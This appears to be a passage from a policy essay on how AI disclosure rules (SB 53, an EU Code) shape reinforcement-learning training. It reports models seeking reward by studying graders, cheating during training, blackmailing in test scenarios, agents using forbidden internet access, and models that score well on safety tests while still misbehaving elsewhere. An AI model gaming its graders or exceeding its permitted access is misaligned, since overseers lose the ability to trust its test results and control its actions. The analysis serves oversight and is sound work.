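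*Physics of RL* reached this hypothesis with a simplified mathematical model, in which reward-seeking could come to dominate even if it was very rare at the start, as long as the training was varied enough. In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, set out a more general framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. The framework describes mathematically how training pressures make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

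Kutasov and colleagues found that more varied safety training made Claude behave better in unfamiliar situations. This is compatible with the finding above if variety strengthens whatever general strategy the tasks reward. That strategy could be good judgement if the tasks reward it, but it is more likely to be a habit of studying the grader if the graders are easy to fool.

Companies have strong commercial reasons to add more tasks, and more kinds of tasks, to training, and neither regime limits this. Højmark and colleagues recommend checking for reward-seeking both during and after training. The Code's lighter tests during development could include such a check, but developers choose those tests.

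### How disclosure could work indirectly

The duties could still affect training even if companies don't list them as a reason for changing it. A developer that has to describe its training method to the AI Office must first establish what it did, and Anthropic's accidental training on the chain of thought shows that a company may not know. The duty gives staff a reason to check the reward code and keep a record of it. Good records also help after something goes wrong. OpenAI could show that cheating had increased during training because it still had the models' reasoning from past runs and reviewed millions of their attempts.

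A legal duty may also help cautious employees. Someone who wants to halt a training run can argue that the company would otherwise have to explain the problem to a regulator, which may be more persuasive than a general appeal to safety. There is no public example of this, and one case gives reason for doubt. In late May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect, an OpenAI team noticed some forbidden internet access and agents using the message board. The leaders who handled the related security incident in early July did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

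After the accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, another developer that feared contradicting its published framework might install technical safeguards so that it could keep its promises about reward, or it might just promise less. Anthropic describes training on the chain of thought as "something we work hard to avoid", which commits it only to making an effort. The wording is honest, since accidents do happen, but a careful lawyer would also recommend it, so it's hard to tell whether honesty or legal caution shaped it.

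California's lawsuit against OpenAI might eventually produce internal documents or testimony that reveal such effects.

### How published scores could make training worse

Anthropic's experiments show how a developer could improve a published score without making its model much safer. Training on scenarios like those in the blackmail test reduced misbehaviour in that test, especially when the examples included ethical reasoning, but not in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this approach risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it.

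Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on scenarios like those used to test for blackmail, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations very different from those scenarios, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, another released model, which Anthropic did not train on them. A reader who saw only the blackmail results would have thought the two models were about equally safe.

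Direct training of this kind is a tempting way to improve a published rate because a company can produce the scenarios in bulk. The advice conversations needed far less data, but someone had to come up with the idea first, and most of their benefit would show up in tests that nobody had asked the company to publish.

A reward-seeking model would make this worse, because it could score well on honesty tests without being honest when it thought nobody was grading. Further training on those tests might only teach it more about the graders.

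Kutasov and colleagues named Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 as the only production models that Anthropic had trained on situations like those in the blackmail test, so readers know which models' results that training may have affected. SB 53 does not require developers to disclose this information, but the Code might if a developer counts the training as a safety mitigation.
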